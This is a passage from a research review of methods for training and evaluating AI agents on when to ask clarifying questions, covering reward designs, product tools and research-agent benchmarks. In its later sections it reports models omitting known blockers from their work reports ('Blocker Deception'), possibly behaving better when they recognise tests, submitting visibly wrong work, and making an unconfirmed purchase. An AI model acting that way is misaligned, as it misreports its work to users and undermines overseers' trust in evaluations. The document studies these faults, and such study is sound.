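In *CLEAT*, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on task outcomes alone. Its accuracy rose only from 65.7% to 66.1% on IN3, a set of vague and clear requests where the agent should ask only about the vague ones. Its score rose from 26.7% to 42.3% on a set of travel-planning tasks, where the reward included points for drawing out the user's preferences.

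Imitation has the same weakness. *ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn to write code for any request because all their training examples are complete. In one test problem, the description breaks off after "returns True if there are two distinct elements in the list that". DeepSeek Coder wrote a program that looks for duplicates. After training on a mixture that included incomplete problems paired with questions, it asked for the rest of the sentence. The training raised the share of responses that asked questions by up to 40 percentage points and the share of good questions by up to 30.

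Rewarding questions for their own sake leads to over-asking. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. When a language model rewarded it for the quality of its questions, it asked an average of 2.9 per task. When the reward depended on how much the answers revealed, it asked 1.3. The agent solved 13.2% of tasks with the first version, 17.8% with the second and 15.4% with no questions. These success rates differ by only a few tasks, so the difference in the number of questions is the more reliable result.

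### Paying for each gap found

HiL-Bench's register of blockers lets a program check whether each question hits a real gap. Trinh and colleagues use this to replace Ask-F1, which gives one score at the end, with a reward that the agent also receives during the task:

- A question that hits a new blocker earns 0.3.
- An irrelevant or repeated question loses 0.1.
- At the end, the agent earns the share of blockers it found.

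If *h* is the chance that a question hits a new blocker, the first two rules together pay 0.3*h* − 0.1(1 − *h*) on average. This is positive when *h* is above 25%. The third rule adds 1/*b* for each hit on a task with *b* blockers, so asking pays when

(0.3 + 1/*b*)*h* > 0.1(1 − *h*), or *h* > 0.1/(0.4 + 1/*b*).

| Blockers in the task | Chance of a hit above which asking pays |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13.6% |
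| 4 | 15.4% |
| 5 | 16.7% |

With four blockers, the reward makes a hit worth 6.5 questions, or about 20 minutes if a question takes 3 minutes. That is too little if a missed blocker wastes an hour, in which case the agent should ask whenever a question has at least a 5% chance of a hit. If a missed blocker wastes only 10 minutes, 20 minutes is too much and the minimum chance should be 30%, which would require raising the penalty from 0.1 to about 0.24.

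The new reward can conflict with Ask-F1, though Trinh and colleagues say it preserves that metric's aim. For an agent with an Ask-F1 of 60%, asking a question with a 20% chance of a hit would raise the expected reward but lower the expected Ask-F1.

The final reward is also set to zero when the agent finds no blockers, to discourage it from never asking. This changes nothing, because the share of blockers found is already zero in that case. The reward also doesn't depend on solving the task, so an agent could get the full reward while ignoring the answers.

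The researchers trained Qwen3 32B on 120 database tasks and, in a separate run, on 120 coding tasks, using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights. Question precision, blocker recall and pass@3 all improved on 30 held-out tasks of each kind. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other, though less. The researchers chart these gains without giving exact figures, and with only 30 tasks in each test set, one task changes the pass rate by 3.3 percentage points.

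They conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve. That may be true, but the two sets of tasks also share an ask tool, a simulated user and a typical number of blockers. Because the simulated user rejects broad questions, a model could do better on both sets by learning to ask several narrow ones.

Including complete tasks in training would help separate these explanations. They have no blockers, so every question about them would lose 0.1. If one training task in ten were incomplete, and 60% of first questions on those tasks hit a blocker, a model that couldn't tell the two kinds of task apart would have a 6% chance of a hit. That is too low to justify asking, so the model would learn to stay silent. Asking would raise its reward only if it learned to recognise incomplete tasks. In the experiment every task was incomplete, so the model didn't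 need to learn this.

### Punishing early answers

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical and medical questions from which a language model had removed details. Each question came with a rubric listing the missing details. A second language model played the user, assigned the rewards, and scored the final tests on AskBench, the researchers' own benchmark.

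| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the rubric | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the rubric | 0.8 |
| Asks about the whole rubric | 1.0 |
| Answers correctly on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Answers wrongly on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

Before the last turn, even a useless question scores better than an answer, however sure the model is. If an early answer ends the conversation, a correct answer on the first of three turns earns −2.0, while two useless questions followed by the same answer earn −0.6. As written, the reward also gives 0.8 for asking about the same detail twice, a behavior that HiL-Bench penalizes.

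On AskBench's 400 questions with missing details, accuracy rose from 33% to 62%. The share of answers given after the model had obtained every missing detail rose from 21% to 68%. The trained model also beat GPT-4.1 (50%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (57%) and the untrained model when prompted to ask like an expert (49%). Training the same model to imitate good conversations raised accuracy only to 43%, and its score on a test of health advice fell by more than half.

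Part of the improvement may have little to do with asking. The trained model also answered 94% of complete medical exam questions correctly, up from 65%. A companion version, trained to correct false premises, reached 99%, ahead of Gemini's 94%. Scores this high from such a small model suggest that the training data overlapped with the exam or that the model learned what the judge accepts. A different judge still ranked the trained model first on the questions with missing details, so it is less likely that the model just learned what the judge accepts.

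IN3 shows how training affected needless questions. Each of its vague requests comes with a list of missing details and how important each one is. The requests have no correct final answers, so the test measures only how the agent handles them.

| Measure on IN3 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about vague requests | 64.7% | 94.1% |
| Went straight ahead with clear requests | 100% | 62.5% |
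| Under-asking rate | 35.3% | 5.9% |
| Over-asking rate | 0% | 37.5% |

If one request in ten is vague, the trained model is the better choice only when a wrong guess wastes more than about 12 times as much time as a question. If a question takes 3 minutes, a wrong guess would have to cause more than 37 minutes of rework. Zhao and colleagues describe the extra questions as a cautious bias that developers can tune, but they didn't test other reward values.

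The shares reported for IN3 are all multiples of 1/17 or 1/8, which suggests that the test used only 17 vague requests and 8 clear ones. Needless questions on three of the eight clear requests are compatible with a true over-asking rate of about 9% to 76%. The change is in the direction one would expect from this reward, since every training request had something missing.

### Comparing asking with going ahead

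Huang and colleagues reward a question only if it leads to a better result than going ahead would have. To measure this, CLEAT restarts the same task from the same point:

1. The model lists up to six pieces of information it could ask for.
2. It completes the task five times with the same hidden user goal. In two runs it goes ahead, in two it first asks the question that looks most promising, and in one it first asks a different question.
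3. A program subtracts the average score of the runs that went ahead from the average score for each question.
4. These differences train a small controller to predict what each question is worth. The results of the individual runs train the agent itself.

If both runs that went ahead failed and both that asked the promising question succeeded, the question is worth 1. If all four succeeded, it is worth 0, however much the answer revealed about the user. The reward therefore directly estimates the value of information for that agent. The agent may still ask its own questions after going ahead, so the controller learns only what an additional question contributes. The estimates also need to be updated as the agent changes during training, and freezing the controller early lowered scores by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

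CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings, ahead of 13 alternatives built on Qwen3-4B. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. In three customer-service settings it led by only 0.8 to 2.5 points. Each method had three training runs, so leads that small could easily be due to chance.

On IN3, GRPO reached 70.0% accuracy when it could choose from the same kind of question list. Paired comparisons without the controller's guidance on which questions to try reached 79.0%, and the full method reached 84.0%. The comparison between asking and going ahead therefore seems to matter more than the list.

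The full method asked about 85.6% of vague requests, for an under-asking rate of 14.4%, and its exact overall accuracy was 83.95%. Huang and colleagues don't give an over-asking rate, but these figures limit what it can be. If *s* is the share of vague requests, then

0.8395 = 0.856*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *o*).

Accuracy was lower overall than on the vague requests, so it must have been even lower on the clear ones. The over-asking rate *o* is therefore above 16%, and the larger the share of vague requests, the higher it must be.

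| Share of vague requests in the test | CLEAT's over-asking rate | Accuracy of an agent that always asks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 50% |
| 75% | 21% | 75% |
| 90% | 31% | 90% |

If more than 84% of the requests were vague, an agent that always asked would have beaten CLEAT on this measure. Anyone quoting the 83.95% should therefore also give the share of requests that were vague.

Some of the over-asking may occur because CLEAT applies no penalty for asking a question unless a benchmark sets one. The controller asks whenever its highest predicted value for a question is above zero, so a small error can trigger a needless question. If six questions are all worthless and the controller's errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, at least one question will look worthwhile 98% of the time. Real errors are probably correlated, which makes the problem smaller, but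 a threshold slightly above zero would still help.

### Rewarding useful information

Restarting a task five times takes a lot of computing when each run lasts for dozens of steps. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, score the questions without running the task. They trained Qwen3 8B to write one set of questions about an incomplete bug report before a separate coding agent starts work. The reward checks four things in order:

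1. The report doesn't already answer the questions.
2. The questions are specific to this report and differ from one another.
3. The complete report contains the answers, so a user could plausibly give them.
4. The questions concern the kinds of information that most affect success.

Each check contributes a quarter of the reward, and a set that fails one gets nothing for that check or any later one. The weights in the fourth check come from 700 runs with different information missing. Details of the error count most (0.34), and links to outside material count least (0.065). The ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap.

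The model first imitated 3,000 examples and then practised on 1,000 more reports. The researchers tested it on 250 incomplete reports from other projects.

| Source of the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| Imitation training only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Full training | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

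The trained model and GPT-5 differ by only three in the number of bugs fixed, but the trained model asked 41% fewer questions. If each interruption takes a user 2 minutes and each question takes 1, users would spend about 35 minutes per additional bug fixed with the trained model and 54 with GPT-5.

Without the third check, the success rate fell to 24.4%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the drop to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's context, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 nano had the same 34% share and fixed 29.6% of bugs, so something else must also have changed. Even with the full reward, nearly two-thirds of the questions either couldn't be answered from the complete report or were already answered in the incomplete one.

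Deng and colleagues use a single measure instead. During training, they know the user's true goal and calculate the probability the model assigns to it before and after the user's answer. The reward is the increase in average log-probability per word fragment. If the average rises from −1.2 to −0.9, the reward is 0.3. Not asking gets zero and a question that reveals nothing gets about zero, so the reward does little to discourage uninformative questions.

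They trained on 500 retail conversations and tested on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Success rose from 16.5% to 18.3% on retail and from 14.3% to 17.3% on airline, a gain of about two tasks in each. Across five different agents, the average gain was 3.7%. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of reward as an alternative to CLEAT, and it raised IN3 accuracy only from 65.7% to 66.7%.

One of Deng and colleagues' own checks is another reason for caution. When they rewarded the likelihood after the answer without subtracting the likelihood before it, average success fell from 17.8% to 12.8%. But the training method only compares questions asked at the same point in a conversation, where the earlier likelihood is identical. Subtracting it should make no difference unless the two versions treated silence differently, so some of the measured effects may be noise.

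Both methods require knowing what the user left out. *CLAIM* (2026) avoids this requirement by sampling several answers to a request, grouping those with the same meaning, and measuring how much a clarification reduces the spread. If ten answers split five to five before the clarification and nine to one after it, uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. *CLAIM* uses the questions with the largest reductions as training examples. It misses cases where the agent makes the same wrong assumption every time, because the answers then have no spread to reduce.

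### Making the question cost an input

A reward with fixed penalties produces an agent suited to one setting. A developer watching the agent and a manager in meetings would need separately trained versions, unless the agent can take the penalty for asking a question as an input.

Ding and colleagues trained such an agent for looking up facts and testing code. Its prompt states a discount factor γ, the fraction of the reward that remains after each lookup or test, along with estimates of how likely the agent is to be right. For a factual question, the best policy is to look up the answer when

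γ × (chance of success after the lookup) ≥ (chance of success now).

The same rule could apply to questions to a user. If an answer would raise the chance of success from 80% to 90%, the agent should ask at γ = 0.95, because 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, which is more than 0.80. At γ = 0.85 the product is 0.765, so the agent should proceed without asking. To train this behaviour, a developer could vary γ from task to task, state it in the prompt and multiply the reward for success by γ for each question asked.

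Stating the cost isn't enough. Ding and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning didn't teach agents to adapt, so they added probability estimates. Such estimates are harder to get for clarifying questions.

CLEAT's controller predicts what each question is worth, so a developer could require a prediction above *c* instead of above zero, without retraining. Huang and colleagues didn't test this option. The agent could still ask its own questions after the controller decided to go ahead.

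An evaluator can check whether an agent responds properly to a penalty for asking by running the same complete and incomplete tasks at several stated penalties. As the penalty rises, the agent should drop needless questions first and questions about serious gaps last. If it drops both at the same rate, it has only learned to ask fewer questions, regardless of their importance.

### From training tasks to real requests

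Few of these experiments report how often the trained model asks needlessly on complete requests, or include any complete requests in training.

| Method | Complete requests in training | Under-asking rate after training | Over-asking rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues | None | Not reported | Not reported |
| Zhao and colleagues | None | 6% on IN3 | 38% on IN3 |
| Huang and colleagues | Share not stated | 14% on IN3 | Above 16% on IN3 |
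| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | None | Not reported | Not reported |
| Deng and colleagues | Share not stated | Not reported | Not reported |

Adding complete requests to the training set raises the question of how many. Wu and colleagues treat the share of incomplete examples, *r*, as a setting to vary. A model learns this share along with everything else, so an unrealistic value distorts its judgment. If *p* is the share among real users, the correction is

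real odds = training odds × [*p*/(1 − *p*)] / [*r*/(1 − *r*)].

Suppose half of the training requests are incomplete, compared with a tenth of real ones. A request that looks 70% likely to need a question in training (odds of 2.33) is only 21% likely to need one in real use (odds of 0.26). The agent will ask too often unless developers match the training mix to real use or correct the agent's estimates afterwards.

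Rewards tied to a list of known gaps also penalise good questions about gaps that aren't on the list. Even for listed gaps, HiL-Bench's automatic judge recognises only 91% of relevant questions. This only slightly raises the chance a question must have of hitting a gap for asking to break even, from 15.4% to about 17%. Unlisted gaps could do more damage, because the model would learn to avoid a whole kind of useful question.

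The choice of simulated user also affects what a model learns. Deng and colleagues had to use a strict one in training, because a user who volunteered the goal in reply to vague questions let the model collect rewards without learning to ask precise ones. But a model trained with a strict user may learn to avoid open questions, even where a real person would answer them most fully. None of these methods has a published test with real users. CLEAT improved on two kinds of game that were absent from its training, but those were also played by simulated users.

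Training directly on real conversations would be difficult with CLEAT, because nobody can return the same person to the same point in a conversation five times. For work that is easy to undo, a company could instead have the trained agent proceed without asking in a random half of the cases where it would have asked. Comparing the rework in the two halves would show how much rework the agent's questions save the people who answer them.

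## How coding and research products handle questions

The company behind a product decides when its agent may ask a question, what the question looks like and what happens if the user doesn't reply. These choices can make the agent ask too much or too little, regardless of how the model was trained, and they change from one release to the next.

### Claude Code's question tool

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users questions through a tool called AskUserQuestion. *Seeing like an agent*, Anthropic's undated article on designing tools for agents, describes the tool's goal as improving Claude's ability to ask questions. Anthropic's undated documentation for developers who build their own applications on Claude Code explains how the tool works.

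Claude calls the tool when a task has several valid approaches and it needs more direction. A call contains one to four questions, each with two to four suggested answers. If the user wants help choosing the technology for a mobile app, Claude might ask which platforms the app is for and whether to write one version for all of them or a native version for each. Questions are especially common in plan mode, where Claude explores the code and asks what it needs to know before proposing a plan.

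Taken literally, that criterion would lead to over-asking, because nearly every programming task has several valid approaches and the user often doesn't care which one the agent picks. A similar phrase, "multiple valid solutions", may have contributed to the needless questions in the shopping tests. The documentation describes the tool to developers, though, and Claude's own instructions may be stricter. In practice, testing has found under-asking instead. Codex and Google's Antigravity have similar tools, called requestUserInput and ask_question. When Trinh and colleagues tested all three products on incomplete tasks in May 2026, none used its tool much.

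The menu format helps when a request has a few possible readings, because the user only has to pick one. Four options can separate four readings at once, which a single yes/no question can't do. Each question also has its own place for an answer, so users are less likely to answer one and overlook the rest. Developers can also have Claude attach a mockup to each option, which helps with choices that are hard to judge from a description, such as page layouts.

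Menus work less well when a fact is missing. If the agent needs a timeout in milliseconds that nobody wrote down, the right number will rarely be among its suggestions. The user then has to type it, which in an application built on Claude Code requires the developer to provide an "Other" field. This may be one reason the agents in the May tests did better with an added ask tool, since an agent can't guess the missing information in HiL-Bench.

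Claude Code also stops to get permission, for example before it deletes a file. The application receives these requests through the same function as clarifying questions, which are about what the user wants rather than what Claude may do. An evaluator who counts every pause will overstate how often the agent asks for missing information, and will mistake looser permission rules for a fix to over-asking.

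Developers can also switch questions off by accident. If they restrict the agent to a list of tools, such as those for reading and searching files, Claude can't ask anything unless the list includes AskUserQuestion. Subagents, which handle parts of a job for Claude, don't have the tool, so one that finds a gap has to guess or report the problem to the main agent. Either limit can cause under-asking in Claude Code, so both are worth checking before blaming the model.

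### OpenAI's rule for GPT-6 Astra

The September 2026 launch announcement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a rule closer to the value of information. The model fills routine gaps from context and asks a focused question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can continue work that doesn't depend on the answer while it waits. If the user doesn't respond, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer on consequential decisions.

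The rule usefully excludes questions like "Is this for the finance team?" when the agent would build the same report either way. However, it leaves out the chance that the agent's guess is wrong and the burden of the question. It would therefore let the agent ask what to name a temporary file, or ask a question when it is already 99% sure of the answer, because the answer could change the outcome in both cases.

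OpenAI says that Astra is better at these decisions than earlier models, but none of the benchmarks in its announcement measures question-asking. Other researchers' results are mixed. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, asking more questions helped Astra get the facts it needed, but on Li and colleagues' website tasks, few of its questions were about something the user had left out.

OpenAI tests for one kind of over-asking. The system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model from early 2026, includes an evaluation called "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", a fault OpenAI had earlier found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Surprisingly, the evaluation appears among the tests for deceptive behaviour. A needless "Shall I go ahead?" might let a model look careful while it puts off the work, but it could just as well be a harmless habit. A developer that trains against confirmations should also track how often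 the model under-asks, because it could learn to drop necessary questions along with the needless ones.

### Asking first, planning first or asking along the way

Products combine four basic designs.

| Design | Example | Over-asking is likelier | Under-asking is likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before the work | Claude Code's plan mode | About details the agent could find or do without | About gaps that appear only during the work |
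| A plan for the user to check | Claude Code's plan mode | In effect, because users must read a plan even for a complete request | When the plan doesn't mention the gap |
| Questions during the work | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | When the user has moved on to something else | When the agent takes dependent work for independent work |
| Stated assumptions | GPT-6 Astra in Codex, if nobody replies | Never | On every gap that only the user could fill |

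Gulati and colleagues found that on short tasks, answers about the goal soon lose most of their value, so it is better to ask about an unclear goal early. But an agent that can ask only at the start has a reason to ask about everything that might matter later. This fits the behavior of the planning agent that Pu and colleagues tested, which asked more often about details it didn't need. Claude Code's plan mode reduces the risk of unnecessary questions by having Claude explore the code first.

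A plan shows the user the agent's assumptions without asking about each one, but the user has to read it even when the request was complete. Suppose reading a plan takes 2 minutes, one request in ten has a gap, and the user spots the wrong assumption half the time. If a wrong guess wastes *L* minutes, the plan saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × *L* minutes per request, which exceeds the reading time only if *L* is more than 40. Users who have just answered questions may also read the plan less carefully, as participants in Zheng and colleagues' study did with the assistant's answers.

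Commercial products have differed from the start in how they check a request with the user. When Google launched Deep Research in December 2024, it showed the user a research plan to revise or approve before it began searching. OpenAI's deep research, launched in February 2025, usually asked a few questions first. Cursor, the coding tool since renamed Grok Build, added a plan mode in October 2025 that did both. Later versions of all three may work differently.

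Asking questions during the work lets the agent first find out what it can on its own. This used to mean that all work stopped until the user replied, but Codex's approach removes much of that delay. It also makes asking early more attractive, as Wang and colleagues' model predicts for an agent with other work to do. However, the agent may misjudge which work doesn't depend on the reply. If it asks which database to use and meanwhile writes queries that only one of them accepts, an hour of work may be wasted when the user answers.

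Users can also add missing details without waiting for the agent to ask. Claude Code lets an application pass on messages while the agent works, so a user who sees it going wrong can correct it. This helps only if the model interprets the message correctly. OpenAI says its earlier models sometimes mistook such messages for new goals and lost track of the original request, and that GPT-6 Astra does this less.

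### When nobody is there to answer

According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code asks a question, the run stays paused until the application returns an answer, indefinitely if necessary. This keeps the agent from guessing wrong, but the task makes no progress in the meantime. If the program can't keep running that long, the developer can have it save the session, exit and resume later. Developers can also set up an email or phone notification for when Claude is waiting for an approval.

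Whether an agent should wait for an answer or guess depends on how much time a wrong guess would waste. Suppose a developer starts a job at six in the evening, and ten minutes later the agent reaches a gap on which its best guess has a 30% chance of being wrong. If it waits, the job isn't done at nine the next morning, and the developer loses 2 hours. If it guesses, the expected loss is 0.3*L*, where *L* is the time a wrong guess wastes. Waiting is better only if *L* is more than 400 minutes. The agent should guess if a mistake would mean an hour of rework (an expected loss of 18 minutes, against 120 for waiting), but wait if a mistake would delete a database that takes 40 hours to restore (12 hours against 2).

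OpenAI's split between routine and consequential decisions follows the same logic. Waiting for an answer is even more worthwhile if the agent continues with other work while it waits. If three-quarters of the job doesn't depend on the answer, waiting delays the developer by perhaps 30 minutes instead of 120, and it becomes the better choice once a wrong guess would waste more than 100 minutes.

All of this relies on the agent recognising when a decision is consequential, and agents sometimes don't. The model in Xu and colleagues' benchmark that charged a purchase to a card the user had never confirmed evidently treated the choice of card as routine. For the worst cases, a company that runs agents overnight can instead list the actions an agent must always ask about before taking, such as payments, deletions and messages to customers.

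Some pauses come from monitoring rather than from gaps in the request. For Astra, OpenAI runs a monitoring system that stops activity it flags as potentially unauthorized. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the action. In the API, which developers use to run the model in their own software, the task stops. OpenAI acknowledges that these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Users will probably experience the interruptions as needless questions, but making the model better at judging incomplete requests would not remove them.

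Codex also has an automatic reviewer, Auto-review, that can refuse an action. On OpenAI's internal safety test for computer use, Auto-review lowered the rate of bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Automatic review can stand in for an absent user when the agent needs a decision on whether an action is safe, but not when it needs to know which of two columns the user wants it to forecast.

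### Obstacles the agent doesn't mention

Acting on an assumption is tolerable if the agent tells the user. The September announcement doesn't say whether Codex lists the assumptions it makes after a question goes unanswered. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that OpenAI's next two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

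OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, repeats the card's summary that the models were more likely to leave out *known* obstacles when reporting their work. If the agent knew about the obstacle, training it to notice gaps would not help. In some HiL-Bench runs, agents similarly had clear evidence that their output was wrong and submitted it anyway. Trinh and colleagues also found in their May 2026 tests that GPT-5.5 in Codex often submitted work despite visible errors.

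An agent can tell the user about an obstacle without stopping to ask a question. Suppose a user wants the year's total from twelve monthly sales files, and the March file is missing. The agent could stop and ask for it. It could also add up the other eleven and say that March is missing, which many users would prefer to an interruption. If it gives the eleven-month total as the total for the year, the user has a wrong number and no reason to check it.

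The last two runs both count as "did not ask", so an evaluator who records only questions will miss a change like the one in GPT-6.2. For example, suppose a gap takes 10 minutes to fix if the agent mentions it and 120 minutes if the user discovers it later. If the agent mentions 90% of the gaps it doesn't ask about, the user loses an average of 21 minutes on each of them. If it mentions 70%, the user loses 43 minutes, about twice as much, even though the ask rate is the same.

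OpenAI says that instructions added to Codex substantially reduce the omissions. These instructions are part of the harness, so a company that uses the same models in its own software should test for omissions and probably write similar instructions. According to the system card's summary, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. If it reports obstacles more faithfully when it recognises a test, omissions will be more common in ordinary use than in tests.

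### What research agents do with incomplete queries

Research agents write long reports with citations, so a user may have to read several pages before noticing that the agent answered a different question. In October 2026, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* introduced UNDERSPEC-DR, which compares the reports agents write for complete queries with those they write for incomplete versions of the same queries.

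The paper's types of gap come from real use. Three junior researchers used DR Tulu, an openly available research agent, for two weeks and rewrote their queries until they were satisfied with the answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information that the first one lacked. The first query omitted the scope (such as a period, place or population) in 45% of these cases, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. Some queries lacked more than one of these.

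GPT-5.4 mini then removed the same kinds of information from queries in three benchmarks, and two of the researchers checked the results. The rewritten queries were natural enough that GPT-4o distinguished them from people's own first attempts with 58% accuracy in one run and 54% in another, close to chance.

DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools each answered both versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each report out of 100 against the original, complete query, so the scores below measure how well an agent met a need that the user had only partly expressed.

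| Benchmark and agent | Complete query | No preferences | No scope | Vague terms | All three | Loss with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResearchQA** | | | | | | |
| DR Tulu | 79.1 | 69.4 | 61.5 | 56.5 | 29.4 | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 61.0 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 21.5 | 65% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.0 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 33.4 | 60% |
| **ScholarQA-Bench** | | | | | | |
| DR Tulu | 47.7 | 50.4 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 30.8 | 36% |
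| GPT-5.4 with tools | 52.4 | 49.5 | 48.9 | 49.6 | 37.7 | 28% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.8 | 41.4 | 35.7 | 39.5 | 20.7 | 53% |
| **DeepResearch Bench** | | | | | | |
| DR Tulu | 45.7 | 44.1 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 25.8 | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 39.1 | 38.7 | 35.9 | 32.5 | 21.4 | 45% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.1 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 40% |

(The middle columns cover only queries that contained such a detail, so they aren't exactly comparable with the first.)

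Removing the scope or terminology from a query usually lowered scores more than removing the preferences. In one query, a user asked about nebulized tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 83 to 42. When "a fungus" replaced the name of a species in another query, DR Tulu's report included other fungi and its score fell from 75 to 25. Some omissions were harmless, though, and DR Tulu scored 100 on a question about treating eczema with methotrexate with or without the detail that the disease was moderate to severe.

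The paper suggests that agents with stronger research skills depend more on a complete query, but the evidence is mixed. On ResearchQA, the two specialised agents lost more points than GPT-5.4, but all three lost a similar share of their scores. On ScholarQA-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored highest on the complete queries and lost the least.

The share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them hardly changed when requests lacked all three kinds of detail, going from 50% to 51% for DR Tulu and from 71% to 69% for GPT-5.4. Users therefore cannot tell from how well the citations support the claims whether a report answers the right question.

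### How often the research agents asked

GPT-5.4 mini classified how each agent handled the missing information, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample (kappa 0.92). The figures below are for the queries that lacked all three kinds of detail. They combine the paper's results for the three benchmarks, weighted by number of queries.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Noticed nothing |
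|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.6% | 17.0% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 15.8% | 12.5% | 71.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.1% | 10.4% | 88.5% |

If every one of these queries needed a question, GPT-5.4 under-asked on 84% of them and the other two on about 99%. Those rates are somewhat too high, because a few of the missing details probably didn't matter. Also, nothing in the agents' instructions suggested that a query might be incomplete.

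GPT-5.4 asked more often when the gap in a query was easier to see. On ResearchQA, it asked clarifying questions on 9.5% of the queries with vague terms and 1.7% of those with no scope, though its scores were about equally low on both. A vague phrase like "a fungus" looks odd in a technical question, while a query missing its patient group or time period still reads as an ordinary, broader question.

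In three of the four kinds of incomplete query, agents that stated an assumption lost more points than agents that didn't notice the gap. The paper suggests that agents overlook a gap mostly when it is mild and a plausible guess will do, and I see no reason in the data to prefer another explanation. The result therefore doesn't mean that stating assumptions makes reports worse.

The scoring also penalizes asking, because nobody answered the agents' questions and a run that ended in one probably earned few points or none. If GPT-5.4's questions on ResearchQA scored zero, it averaged about 26 instead of 21.5 on the remaining stripped queries, and its loss was 57% instead of 65%. The paper doesn't give ask rates for the complete queries either, so GPT-5.4, which asks more readily, could also be asking needless questions. Running the same classifier on the agents' responses to those queries would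 give an over-asking rate.

More searching didn't make up for the missing details. When all three kinds of detail were missing, every agent jumped between aspects of the topic more often and narrowed its searches less often. Fewer search words came from the user's query and more had no visible source, which suggests that the agents were filling the gap from their training. They found more new documents but didn't use more of those documents' vocabulary in later searches. Similarly, among Tao and colleagues' search agents, those that kept searching and then guessed did no better than those that guessed at once.

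The paper proposes using the share of untraceable search words as a sign that a query is incomplete. A harness could prompt the agent to ask the user for clarification when the share gets high. So far the evidence is a difference in averages, and a complete query on an obscure subject might also raise the share. Someone would have to test whether the measure can tell if an individual query is incomplete before building it into a product.

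These results come from two research systems, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, and a general model with search tools, not from the research modes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell. The paper left out closed products because they don't reveal their search steps, and it notes that they may handle clarification differently. A product that always asks a few questions first, as OpenAI's did at launch, would have a far higher ask rate than GPT-5.4's 16%.

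A research agent has good reason to ask before it starts, because a wrong guess can waste much more of the user's time than a clarifying question. Suppose the user spends 25 minutes reading a report on the wrong question and working out what went wrong. Answering a clarifying question might take only 1 minute, since a user who has just typed the query is still at the screen. Asking then saves time on average if the agent's guess has more than a 4% chance of being wrong.

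### What a company can learn from its own logs

Of the junior researchers' first queries, 87% (176 of 203) were incomplete. This is not a reliable estimate for first queries in general, because the participants shared only conversations in which the first answer had disappointed them. A company that logs every request, including those that succeed at the first attempt, can estimate what share of requests users later have to complete.

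Developers can also use logs to check whether an agent's questions are worth asking. Claude Code passes each question to the application with its suggested answers, so a developer can tell Claude to list its best guess first and then record what users choose. The share of replies that differ from the best guess estimates *p*, the chance that the agent would have guessed wrong. If users pick the first option in 360 of 400 cases, *p* is 10%, and a 3-minute question is worth asking only if a wrong guess would waste more than 30 minutes. "I don't know" replies help estimate *r*, the chance of a useful answer.

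People tend to accept the first option in a list, so this method probably underestimates *p*. The developer can check by shuffling the options in a random half of the questions while recording the agent's best guess. Reply time is a poor measure of *c* because it includes time when the user was away or asleep. Question logs also omit gaps the agent didn't ask about, so the company has to look for those in work that users rejected or redid.
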